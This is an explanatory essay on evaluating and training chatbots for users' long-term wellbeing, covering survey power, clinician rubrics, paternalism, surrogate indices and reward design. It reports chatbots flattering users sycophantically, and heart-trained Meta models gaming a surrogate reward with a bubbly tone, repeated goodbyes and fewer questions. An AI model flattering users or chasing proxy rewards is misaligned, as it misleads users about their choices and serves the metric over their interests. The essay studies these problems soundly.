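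By the same formula, the companion trial with 183 people could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so its null result doesn't rule out smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a six-month experiment that divided 9,386 social media users among five alternative ranking algorithms and the platforms' own. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of any two groups could reliably detect a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations.

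Facebook's null result is much more informative. With 50,000 people in each group, its survey could have detected a difference of less than 0.02. Even with only 5,000 of the 100,000 in the group without the changes, it could have detected a difference of about 0.04.

Surveying people before the trial as well as after it reduces the number of answers needed, because the developer can adjust for starting differences. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment cuts the number by about half (a factor of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51), to roughly 3,200 per group. But if only half of those who answer the first survey also answer the second, the developer needs about as many users as before.

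Collecting more answers won't remove the bias if the new version of the chatbot changes who replies. Suppose half of all users are content and half are unhappy, with average scores one standard deviation apart. If content people make up 50% of those who answer in one group and 55% in the other, the group averages will differ by 0.05 standard deviations even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone's wellbeing. The effects being measured here are small enough that this bias could cancel a real effect or create a false one.

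### Comparing releases and finding people at risk

A developer with hundreds of millions of users can form groups of 125,000, but waiting for the results is harder. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, long before a questionnaire could have shown any effect on people's lives. Wellbeing surveys are better suited to checking many updates together. A developer could keep a randomly chosen group on an older version for six months, as Facebook did with its ranking changes, and compare that group with everyone else. If everyone else reported lower wellbeing, the developer would know that something in those six months of updates had done harm, but it would need further tests to find out which update was responsible.

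An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change among a tenth of them. Suppose a new version lowers wellbeing by half a standard deviation among the heaviest tenth of users and affects nobody else. The overall average falls by only 0.05 standard deviations, so a survey of all users needs 6,300 answers per group to detect it. A survey of only the heaviest users needs about 63 answers per group, which means inviting about 1,260 people per group at a 5% response rate.

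To get this benefit, the developer has to choose the subgroups in advance. If it tests 20 subgroups that the new version didn't affect, on average one will appear to show an effect by chance. The developer should also define heavy users by how much they used the chatbot before the experiment, because the new version may turn people into heavy users.

Short symptom scales have thresholds, which allow a different check. Luettgau and colleagues counted how many people rose from below 3 to 3 or above on the PHQ-2 or its equivalent for anxiety, a level that suggests a possible disorder. They also counted how many worsened by at least two points. The rates were about 6–8% in every group. This is reassuring only about large harms, because with about 240 people in the hobby group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to about 12%, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.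 A rise from 7% to 8% among a hundred million users would mean a million more people with worrying symptoms, but detecting it would take about 11,000 people in each group.

### Why it cannot score a single answer

Anderson and colleagues recommend the life satisfaction and flourishing scales for evaluating whole studies, along with outcomes specific to the decision someone faced. They suggest that developers first use follow-up surveys for evaluation, and train on them only where researchers have validated them. They acknowledge the objection that such surveys threaten users' privacy. A company that stores its users' depression scores next to their conversations would hold very sensitive records.

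The founder's wellbeing score could not serve directly as a reward for the chatbot's answer about quitting her job. In the two months after she asks, she might read 500 other replies from the chatbot, about recipes, invoices and a cough. A questionnaire at the end gives one score for the whole period, and that score also depends on her health, her family and how well she slept that week. If the developer used it to reward every reply she had read, the advice about her job would get the same credit as the advice about her cough.

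A developer could learn something about the kind of advice the founder received by randomly giving people who ask whether to quit either candid or encouraging answers. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would again require about 6,300 completed questionnaires from each group. The developer would then know which kind of answer left such people better off on average, but not whether the founder's advice was good for her.

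## Expert judgment and who decides what is good for the user

A small-business adviser could rate the chatbot's reply to the founder the same afternoon, and nobody would have to work out which of 500 replies had changed the founder's life. Her rating would be a forecast of what the reply will lead to, based on having watched other people quit their jobs on the strength of hopeful subscriber numbers.

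Developers can use expert judgment in several ways. Experts can write example answers for the chatbot to imitate, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. They can rate the chatbot's answers, and the developer can train a reward model on the ratings. Or they can write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should and should not contain, and a language model can check replies against it. Rubrics save experts the most time, because one rubric can be used to score any number of replies to the same question.

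For the founder's question, an adviser might award 8 points for saying that nothing supports the figure of 400, 6 for suggesting that the founder sell boxes at weekends first, and 5 for working out when her savings would run out. The adviser might deduct 9 for urging her to quit at once. A reply that did only the first two would score 14 out of 19, or 0.74. The flattering reply would score −9, which the developer would count as zero.

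### OpenAI's work with clinicians

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to improve its replies to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed over several months. Some wrote ideal replies or rated the safety of replies from different models, while others analysed replies or gave general advice. OpenAI compiled detailed guides to good and bad replies about severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It used the guides to train the model and measure the results.

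Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations, comparing the new version of GPT-5 with earlier models. Separately, an automated grader checked the new version and the August version against OpenAI's guides.

| Subject | Replies reviewed by clinicians | Fall in undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o | Replies that followed the guides, August version and new version |
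|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 677 | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians still found between 48 and 61 undesired replies from the new model for every 100 from GPT-4o. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to go wrong, so these figures don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. GPT-4o was also a weak baseline because it had drawn complaints for sycophancy.

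The clinicians' ratings are stronger evidence that the replies improved than the automated scores are, even though the automated scores look better. OpenAI had trained the model on the guides that the grader applied, so a score of 92% mainly shows that the model had learned them.

Users' ratings would have been little use here. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT's users rated messages as rarely as Meta's users left hearts, only one message in ten million would both show such signs and be rated. Some of those ratings would also be misleading, since a person with a delusion may welcome a reply that confirms it. Clinicians can review hundreds of these conversations before a model is released.

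### HealthBench

OpenAI had already tried rubrics on a larger scale. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes a public test made with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The test contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. According to TechRound, each criterion carries up to 10 points or a penalty, and a grader based on GPT-4.1 gives the chatbot's final reply a score between 0 and 1.

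OpenAI published a comparison with its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, in which GPT-4o scored 32% and the reasoning model o3 scored 59.8%. On an especially hard subset, they scored 0% and 31.6%. But all seven models in the comparison scored between 83% and 93% on criteria that at least two physicians had validated. Much of the remaining room for improvement is therefore probably in criteria that rest on one physician's view, or that cover matters less basic than the ones physicians readily agree on.

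Average scores also hide occasional bad answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI research, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than the average, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

Those models are now well behind the leading ones. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, performed about as well as the company's best reasoning models on a combination of health tests that included the newer HealthBench Professional. Even a fixed test can give the wrong score if it is configured incorrectly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company revised its HealthBench results for this reason on September 22, nineteen days after publication.

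By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 sample replies for OpenAI, which turns their comments into rubrics. The company also asked physicians to write their own replies to typical health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 replies in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above the physicians' on every quality it assessed, including accuracy, communication and usefulness for making a health decision. In the panel's judgment, the model also missed warning signs and failed to ask for needed information less often than the physicians did.

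### Looking professional and helping

The panel's verdict may mean that the model gives better advice than a physician writing alone. It may also partly reflect a preference for complete answers, which take a physician an hour to type and a chatbot a few seconds to generate. A reply that lists every possible cause of a headache, with a warning for each, can satisfy a rubric and leave the reader frightened and no clearer about what to do. Only patients' later health could separate these explanations, and the panel judged only text. The UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues suggests that advice that reads well may also do little for the people who follow it.

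Tests of whether a reply breaks a rule measure even less directly whether it helps the user. OpenAI's main measure in its GPT-5.2 results is whether the model produced anything that company policy forbids. GPT-5.2 Thinking passed in 91.5% of difficult mental health conversations, up from 68.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. A curt reply that gave only a helpline number might also pass.

An expert's forecast can also be wrong. In its guides on emotional reliance, OpenAI calls for replies that encourage contact with other people. In one example, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace it. Many clinicians would expect that reply to do more good than one that accepted the compliment. Yet in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a chatbot's warmth made no measurable difference to wellbeing. The clinicians may still be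 right about a vulnerable minority or about years of use, but the trial was too short and too broad to test either possibility.

Experts also see very little of the user's life. The adviser doesn't know that the founder's partner earns enough for both of them, or that the founder dreads going to work every morning. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. The chatbot replies that the other person is probably busy. An expert who graded that reply alone might find nothing wrong with it. But the same reassurance, repeated for weeks, could keep the user from facing the likely answer.

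Developers have begun to address this for the most dangerous cases. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be spread over many messages or hidden in ordinary ones. Its tests of GPT-6 Astra include conversations where no single message shows that the user may intend harm, and a safeguard collects warning signs across separate conversations. For a business adviser to get an equally full picture of the founder, someone she doesn't know would have to read months of her private messages.

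### When experts disagree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. How good this is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. If each clinician had randomly called half of the replies undesirable, two of them would have agreed 50% of the time, and 74%, the midpoint of the reported range, would be about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If each had randomly called only a fifth undesirable, two would have agreed 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and 74% would be less than a fifth of the way.

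In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three psychiatrists trained in the United States each rated the same 360 chatbot replies and agreed very little. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, so most of the variation came from differences between the psychiatrists or from chance.

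The researchers concluded that the psychiatrists disagreed in principle about what a chatbot should do for someone in distress, and that better calibration would not resolve this. The ratings alone cannot establish that conclusion, because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once and the study could not measure how consistently a psychiatrist would rate the same reply.

The cause of the disagreement matters because a developer can average out random disagreement but not a dispute over principle. If the correlations describe the reliability of one psychiatrist's rating, a developer would need 10 to 42 psychiatrists per reply to reach a reliability of 0.8, according to the usual formula for averages. That would be expensive but possible. But suppose half of psychiatrists want a chatbot to give a helpline number as soon as someone mentions suicide, and the other half want it to ask what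 has happened first. Hiring more psychiatrists would only give the developer a more precise estimate of the split. The developer would still have to pick a side or train the chatbot on a compromise that neither half recommends.

The company makes many of these choices before consulting experts. OpenAI says it defines the problem, begins to measure it, and then reviews its definitions with outside experts. These experts can object to the definitions, but OpenAI decides which objections to accept.

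### The paternalism objection

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for their own good. An adviser can tell the founder that her subscriber forecast has no basis, but has no special authority on how much security she should give up for independence. If the adviser marks down every reply that supports quitting, and a developer trains a chatbot on those ratings, the adviser's caution becomes part of the advice that millions of people receive. The objection of paternalism applies even if the founder would be happier keeping her job, because she is entitled to take the risk.

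Anderson and colleagues compare the chatbot they want to a therapist, a mentor and a parent who sometimes refuses a child candy. The parent is an awkward comparison for software that advises adults. Adults usually choose their therapist or mentor and can leave, but the founder did not choose the experts behind her chatbot and may not know they exist.

OpenAI already makes one such decision for ChatGPT users by routing sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. It announced this plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) and later reported doing so even when a conversation had begun with another model. A system like this will often act on false alarms because the conversations it is meant to detect are so rare. In a million messages, about 100 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged one in every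 thousand of the others would flag about 1,090 messages, more than nine in ten of them false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

One reply is that a chatbot trained on immediate approval also steers people. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery swayed how participants judged their own disputes. Removing the experts would leave that influence in place and make it harder to notice. This shows that approval ratings aren't neutral, but not that experts should replace them.

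A better reply, at least for advice, is that experts can judge the facts and reasoning in an answer and leave the decision to the user. The adviser could stop penalizing answers that encourage the founder to quit and instead reward answers that state how many subscribers the business would need to cover the rent. The founder could then quit knowing what the business would need. She would have more control over her choice than if the chatbot had flattered her, since a flattering answer would leave out information she needs.

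That answer works less well for emotional reliance, where the disagreement is about how much human company a good life needs. A housebound person may have thought hard about this and still prefer the chatbot.

Severe mental illness weakens the objection for another reason. Deferring to people's choices makes most sense when they can weigh their options, and someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts may not be able to. In OpenAI's sample reply to such a user, the chatbot says plainly that nothing can steal or insert thoughts, offers ways to calm down, and suggests talking to a friend or doctor. This contradicts the user's belief but doesn't stop them from doing anything.

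### What people say they ideally want

A developer could also let each user set the standard. Most people can tell the difference between what they feel like doing and what they wish they felt like doing. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested whether a recommendation system could use that difference.

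Researchers first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various news articles, and trained separate models to predict the two answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 articles. The system then recommended one of ten others: the article it predicted they would actually most want to read, the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, or one at random. The models were modestly accurate. The article they ranked first was among a person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick.

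The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. For example, the system aiming at ideals was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to suggest content about a paternity scandal.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
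| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Khambatta and colleagues had all participants read the recommended article, even if they had not chosen it, so the later answers do not come only from people who wanted to read it. People enjoyed the ideal recommendations less but valued them more. No one else had to decide what was good for the participants, which is the method's main attraction as an answer to paternalism.

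The experiment has an important weakness as evidence about wellbeing. Immediately after reading one article, participants said whether they felt better off, so their answers were also a short-term approval signal. Someone who reads finance tips may feel better off without ever opening a savings account. The researchers also chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed widely, so the gains on an ordinary feed would probably be smaller.

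Later studies with related measures cast some doubt on the idea that users will reward a service for serving their ideals. Bakhshi and colleagues found that "worth your time" answers did not help predict who would return, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made participants more willing to come back. But neither team asked people about their ideals, so these results don't directly contradict the experiment.

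People may also be poor guides to their own preferences. The founder, for example, might say she ideally wants blunt criticism because serious founders are supposed to want it. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns that stated preferences alone are not a solution, because people often know what they prefer without knowing why. It recommends combining them with other signals, including behaviour.

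### An opt-in wellbeing mode

Anderson and colleagues propose an optional wellbeing mode that would sit alongside a developer's ordinary chatbot. Users would choose how much guidance they get by picking a role for the chatbot. If the founder asked about quitting, a *concierge* would do as she said and draft her resignation letter. A *collaborator* would go through the plan with her, and a *coach* would challenge it, perhaps by asking where the figure of 400 came from.

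When the chatbot disagreed, it would have to give a short reason based on evidence or the user's stated goals. It might say that she had wanted never to miss a rent payment and that her savings covered only five months. She could then overrule it, change her goal or switch roles. The chatbot could also point out patterns, such as repeated requests for reassurance or lost sleep, and ask whether she wanted a different role. Developers would publish what each mode optimizes for and repeat the same tests after every major update. OpenAI's results show why this matters. GPT-5.1, which followed the October work with clinicians, scored lower than GPT-5.2 on suicide, mental health and emotional reliance.

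Anderson and colleagues respond to four objections. One is that training on general preferences is the right default, because a chatbot devoted to wellbeing would seem preachy and drive users away. They reply that the default can stay, since the wellbeing mode is optional. Another is that long-term outcomes are too noisy to measure and that collecting them invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that this is difficult and propose collecting only a few signals from volunteers, but they point out that engagement and retention already shape people's lives without anyone auditing the effects.

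Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that users choose the role, see the reasons and can reverse the choice. They concede that defaults, labels and menu design can still steer people, and want those audited as well. The remaining view is that developers could get the same benefits from menus, reminders and other product features without changing how they train the model. Anderson and colleagues think such features would constantly have to counteract a model trained to please, and that later product decisions could gradually weaken them.

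The proposal does not include a trial of the mode. Making the mode optional answers the paternalism objection but may also limit its benefits. People who want criticism will switch on the coach, but those absorbed in a flattering conversation may see no need for it, especially if they already consider the chatbot objective. A developer could invite everyone to choose a role at sign-up, before a conversation has given them a reason to prefer flattery.

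The developer needs to handle the override with similar care. Suppose the founder picks the coach on Sunday and switches to the concierge on Tuesday, when the coach criticizes her plan. She has every right to switch, but if the developer treats each switch as a failure and trains the coach to prevent it, the coach will learn to criticize less, and the reward will again favour immediate approval. The developer could instead honour the switch without training on it, and ask her a few weeks later whether she was glad she made it.

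## Turning a late and sparse signal into a training reward

If the developer asks the founder a few weeks later, it gets one answer, but training needs a score for each of the hundreds of replies she has read by then. Credit assignment means working out which of those replies caused the later outcome.

Linking an outcome to individual replies is harder when the outcome is broad. Suppose the 500 replies each user reads in two months together account for 1% of the variance in users' wellbeing scores, in equal shares. Each reply then accounts for 0.002%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.0045. Detecting a correlation that small, with the usual 5% threshold and 80% power, takes about 390,000 completed questionnaires. The shares won't be equal in practice, but the developer can't tell from the score which replies mattered more.

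A developer could give every reply the final score. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) calls this kind of reward "temporally flat" because useful questions, mistakes and later repairs all get the same credit. It can still work for short tasks, where the training program runs several conversations from the same request and compares the results. A mistake that usually leads to failure will eventually show up, although the comparison provides no signal when every attempt at a request succeeds or every attempt fails. This comparison isn't possible for the founder, whose two months can't be rerun.

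It helps to choose an outcome that can be traced to a specific earlier interaction. Pinterest wanted to know which recommendations bring people back, sometimes weeks later, when notifications or a change of mood might equally explain the visit. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's solution, which counts only returns to items that a person had saved and credits the earlier save. Ranking with this measure raised the number of active users by 0.1%. A follow-up rating has a similar advantage because it is tied to a particular conversation.

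### Predicting the late outcome from early measurements

Economists face the same delay when they want to know whether a job training programme will raise earnings a decade later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into a single prediction of the late outcome:

surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

The surrogate index is the expected late outcome Y for someone with early measurements S and starting characteristics X. A chatbot developer would estimate it from past users for whom it has both the early measurements and the late outcome. The developer would then run a short experiment on a new version, calculate the index for each participant, and compare the groups' averages.

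Suppose the late outcome is life satisfaction after a year. Among past users, each extra point on a one-week follow-up rating predicts 0.10 more points of life satisfaction, and testing a plan on real customers within a month predicts 0.20 more. If a new version raises the average rating by 0.2 points and the share of people who test their plans by 5 percentage points, its predicted effect on life satisfaction is 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.03 points.

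Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training experiment that had followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. Six quarters of records on employment, earnings and welfare payments gave an estimate close to the true long-term effect. For employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than with the nine-year data, because the index leaves out later changes unrelated to the programme.

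The key assumption is surrogacy, which means that the chatbot version a person used must not help predict the late outcome once the developer knows that person's early measurements and starting characteristics. The early measurements must also predict the late outcome in the same way for past users and for people in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with advertising. Clicks on informative adverts may predict purchases well, but a clickbait advert can attract many clicks from people with no interest in the product. Flattery could distort the index in the example in the same way. If past users gave high ratings mostly to advice that had helped them, a flattering version's high ratings would raise the index's prediction of future life satisfaction. Adding measurements that flattery is less likely to affect, such as whether people tested their plans, reduces the error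 but may not remove it.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) describes other ways the assumptions can fail. One is a direct effect that bypasses the early measurements. A chatbot might slowly draw someone away from friends without leaving any sign in the first month. Another is a hidden cause. Well-organized founders may be more likely both to test their plans and to be satisfied a year later, so the index would count some of the benefit of being organized as a benefit of testing. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this kind of hidden cause leads to overestimates, and short-term engagement can rise while long-term retention falls.

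Detecting these failures requires at least a few long experiments, because no one in the data used to build the index has both a known chatbot version and a known late outcome. The need for long experiments was also the main conclusion of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, which Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Evaluating for the Long Term*. They cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which estimates made by observing users without randomization sometimes got the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

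The participants preferred to learn an index from past experiments, where randomization rules out hidden causes, but few companies have run enough experiments to do this. An index with six early measurements needs at least six long experiments, all testing the same kind of change as the one being evaluated. An index learned from changes to notifications might not be useful for evaluating changes to a chatbot's tone.

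*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to training, because it used an index to choose how to treat individual customers. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of revenue. A targeting rule built directly on one to six months of revenue did not do detectably better than the company's existing practice. The index-based rule performed about as well as one built on the actual 18-month results, although the test comparing them had little power to find a difference.

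### Scoring replies and conversations

A surrogate index is designed to compare groups of people, but training a chatbot requires scores for individual replies or conversations. Anderson and colleagues rank three options for producing these scores by cost.

The easiest approach is to score each reply for behaviours that psychological research links to wellbeing. Their examples are helping the user live with uncertainty instead of settling it too early, inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective, and comforting the user without endorsing their beliefs. A reply to the founder could acknowledge how much she dreads going to work, say that nobody can yet know whether 400 people will subscribe, and ask how her partner sees the risk. A language model could check for these behaviours as soon as the chatbot replied.

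This reward is easy to compute because it uses no late signal. But a behaviour that helps people in therapy may not help when a chatbot imitates it a hundred times a month. Anderson and colleagues say that researchers still need to validate the behaviours against outcomes that matter. A developer could start by checking whether replies that score well on these behaviours also get better follow-up ratings.

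A value model, which requires more resources, takes a conversation up to some point and predicts the eventual outcome. The developer trains it on past conversations that have late ratings, cutting each transcript off at different points, and then rewards each new reply by how much it changes the prediction.

Suppose the value model predicts, from the founder's opening message, a 0.40 chance that she will later call the chatbot's advice good. The chatbot asks where the figure of 400 came from, and the prediction rises to 0.45. It suggests selling boxes at weekends, and the prediction rises to 0.65. It adds that the idea is wonderfully original, and the prediction falls to 0.60. Each reply's reward is the change in the prediction, so the three replies receive 0.05, 0.20 and −0.05, and the chatbot gets feedback on each one long before her rating arrives.

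Reinforcement learning researchers have a way to do this without changing what the chatbot is ultimately trained to achieve. *TRACE* (2026) and Anderson and colleagues both point to potential-based shaping, which treats the prediction as a temporary loan. At the end of the conversation the training program subtracts the last prediction, 0.60, and when the founder's real rating arrives, adds it. The total is then

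0.05 + 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.60 + rating = rating − 0.40

Every conversation that begins with the same message loses the same 0.40, so the chatbot gains nothing overall from replies that raise the prediction without improving the rating.

That guarantee depends on having the rating, and most conversations will never get one. If the developer uses the last prediction in place of the missing rating, the value model becomes another reward model whose mistakes the chatbot can learn to exploit. Those mistakes may also accumulate over many turns, as *MICA* (2026) warns about this kind of estimate in emotional support conversations. In *CollabLLM*, Wu and colleagues avoid a learned prediction by simulating the rest of the conversation, but they then rely on the simulator. A value model also predicts only the outcome that someone chose for it, so if that outcome is retention, it will reward replies that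 bring people back.

The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations and train the chatbot to produce conversations like the better one. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, explain why turn-by-turn ratings can mislead. A rater who sees one turn will usually prefer a direct answer over a request for more details. Only someone who sees the rest of the conversation can tell whether the extra details led to a much better answer.

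Lang and colleagues tested this with a chatbot that taught a simulated student. A language model compared complete lessons using written principles of effective learning, and training on its choices worked better than methods that treated each turn as a separate problem. The comparison covered the whole lesson but not what the student remembered a month later. In another test, the same approach trained a chatbot car dealer to get a higher price from simulated buyers, and did as well as training directly on the sale price. Comparing whole conversations helps users only if the comparison rewards what is good for them.

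Anderson and colleagues want to compare pairs of conversations by later results, such as lower regret. This avoids dividing the credit among replies, but the developer has to wait for both results. The two conversations will also usually involve different people, whose circumstances may explain the difference in results unless the developer varies the advice at random.

Late ratings do not have to come in pairs. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers, threw away one answer from each pair, and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on pairs. However, the gap became marginal only above 100,000 examples, and few developers will have that many late ratings.

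### Weighing the present against the future

However the developer obtains its long-term score, it will probably combine that score with an immediate one. Immediate ratings are plentiful and still useful for matters such as clarity. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

reward = (1 − w) × immediate score + w × predicted long-term score

Suppose the flattering answer to the founder has an immediate score of 0.8 and a long-term score of 0.3, while the candid answer scores 0.5 and 0.6.

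| Weight on the long-term score (w) | Flattering answer | Candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The answers and their scores are the same in every row, yet the chatbot would learn to flatter at a weight of 0.3 and to be candid at 0.7. The right weight depends on how much present satisfaction the developer is willing to give up for a later benefit, so it can't be determined from the data.

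The table also takes the long-term scores at face value. One video or social platform's survey predictions, as noted earlier, had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers, and predictions about outcomes months away may well do worse. At 0.2, and assuming a straight-line relationship, the expected real rating moves by only a fifth as much as the prediction:

expected difference in real rating = 0.2 × difference in prediction

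An answer that scores 2 standard deviations higher on the prediction is expected to score only 0.4 standard deviations higher on the real rating. Much of the remaining variation is unpredictable. If both scores follow a bell curve, an answer predicted to be 2 standard deviations above average still has about a one in three chance of being below average on the real rating.

In the founder's example, if the long-term scores have the same spread as the real ratings, the candid answer's lead of 0.3 shrinks to an expected 0.06. The candid answer then wins only if w is above 0.83 (0.3/0.36). A developer that discounts its weak predictions therefore has to give them most of the weight, or immediate approval will decide nearly every case. But a heavy weight also means training hard on a score that is mostly error, and the chatbot will learn some of that error.

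Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, show how much these choices matter in practice. They scored a health coach on user satisfaction, the success of tools such as web search, and a small measure of engagement. Satisfaction had a weight of 0.6 and tool success 0.2 for people with low health literacy, compared with 0.3 and 0.5 for people with high health literacy. They used past conversations to estimate how the coach would have scored if it had always used a tool or never had.

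Always using a tool had a higher weighted total than never using one, at 0.30 against 0.04. With satisfaction and the weights left out, never using a tool scored higher, at 0.33 against 0.23. The weighted total also did not show that people with low health literacy and high confidence in themselves had estimated satisfaction 1.4 standard deviations lower when the coach always used a tool. The pilot had only seven users, so it provides little evidence about health coaching, but it shows that a developer can change which option scores higher by changing the formula.

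A developer could also stop adding the scores together. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness, so a needless goodbye would not earn it. In the founder's case, a minimum long-term score of 0.5 would rule out the flattering answer however much she liked it. Anderson and colleagues similarly propose firm limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation, and would let the weights on other goals vary with the role the user has chosen. A minimum score still relies on the prediction, and a prediction with a correlation of 0.2 would often put answers on the wrong side of that minimum.

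### Hearts as a stand-in for retention

Meta experimented with heart reactions, an immediate signal it picked because it predicts a later one. Han and colleagues compared how well several signals predicted whether new Meta AI users would still be active 8 to 14 days after their first day, adjusting for how much each person had used the chatbot on that first day.

| First-day signal, per 10-point rise in its rate | Change in the odds of still being active |
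|---|---|
| Heart reactions | up 8% |
| Thumbs-up | up 5% |
| Thumbs-down | down 7% |

Hearts had the strongest positive link to retention, so Meta trained on them. The link is modest. If half of a group of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds means about 52% stay. The link is also only a correlation. People who already like the chatbot are likely both to leave hearts and to come back, so training it to get more hearts might not bring more users back.

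Training increased hearts by up to 28% and also produced the bubbly tone and repeated goodbyes described earlier. The increases in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, probably because a question keeps the conversation going. The share of unsafe replies to a set of adversarial prompts rose from 11.4% to about 12.8%. Han and colleagues found that the heart predictor was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

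The live test counted heart reactions. Han and colleagues leave retention as a signal for future work and caution that very long-term signals can be much harder to model than reactions to a particular reply. Meta's test shows that a developer can raise a surrogate by training on it, but not that the outcome it stands for also rises. A chatbot that ends conversations early and asks fewer questions might even lose users.

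### Learning only from verdicts that users can check

Another way to use sparse feedback is to discard most of it. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small language model attempted 30 tasks a day, and the system trained it each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. All 127 training runs, which lasted up to a year, used simulated users. In most runs, the model had to buy a suitable product in an online shop, and its test performance was scored out of 100.

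When training used the true result to judge the model's work, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then declined. Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that stayed fixed during each run and read only the user's request and reaction. One version of this judge counted polite remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" as signs of success. After one night of training on failures it had counted as successes, three of the five runs with this version fell to scores between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

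Kongsilp then had the judge first decide whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups that the judge read as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. After two weeks, four of five runs scored 53–60, close to the 63 achieved with the true result. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model learned from only about two attempts a day instead of twenty. By day 60, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of the attempts they had learned from were failures. Kongsilp could not establish why the scores fell.

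In the last experiment, the model did a customer service job in which customers could not see whether it had changed their booking or order. The judge read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After training on thanks, the larger of two models completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true results also lowered its score, to 13%, so mistaken thanks were not the only cause. The difference was larger on airline tasks, which both versions had practised. The model completed 35% of these after training on true results and 2% after training on thanks.

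These models were very small and, in the shop, mostly learned to complete a purchase, so a large chatbot might not collapse as easily. The lesson about what a user can know should still apply. A developer that followed Kongsilp's rule would train on the founder's count of her subscribers but not on her opinion of whether she was right to keep her job, so it would learn the least about users' most important decisions.

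### Using late signals to approve or block a release

A developer can avoid most of the credit assignment problem by using late signals only to decide whether to release a new version, which doesn't require knowing which reply made the difference. The developer trains the chatbot on immediate ratings, expert judgment and checkable results, then releases the new version only if late reports from a randomized comparison with the old one are acceptable.

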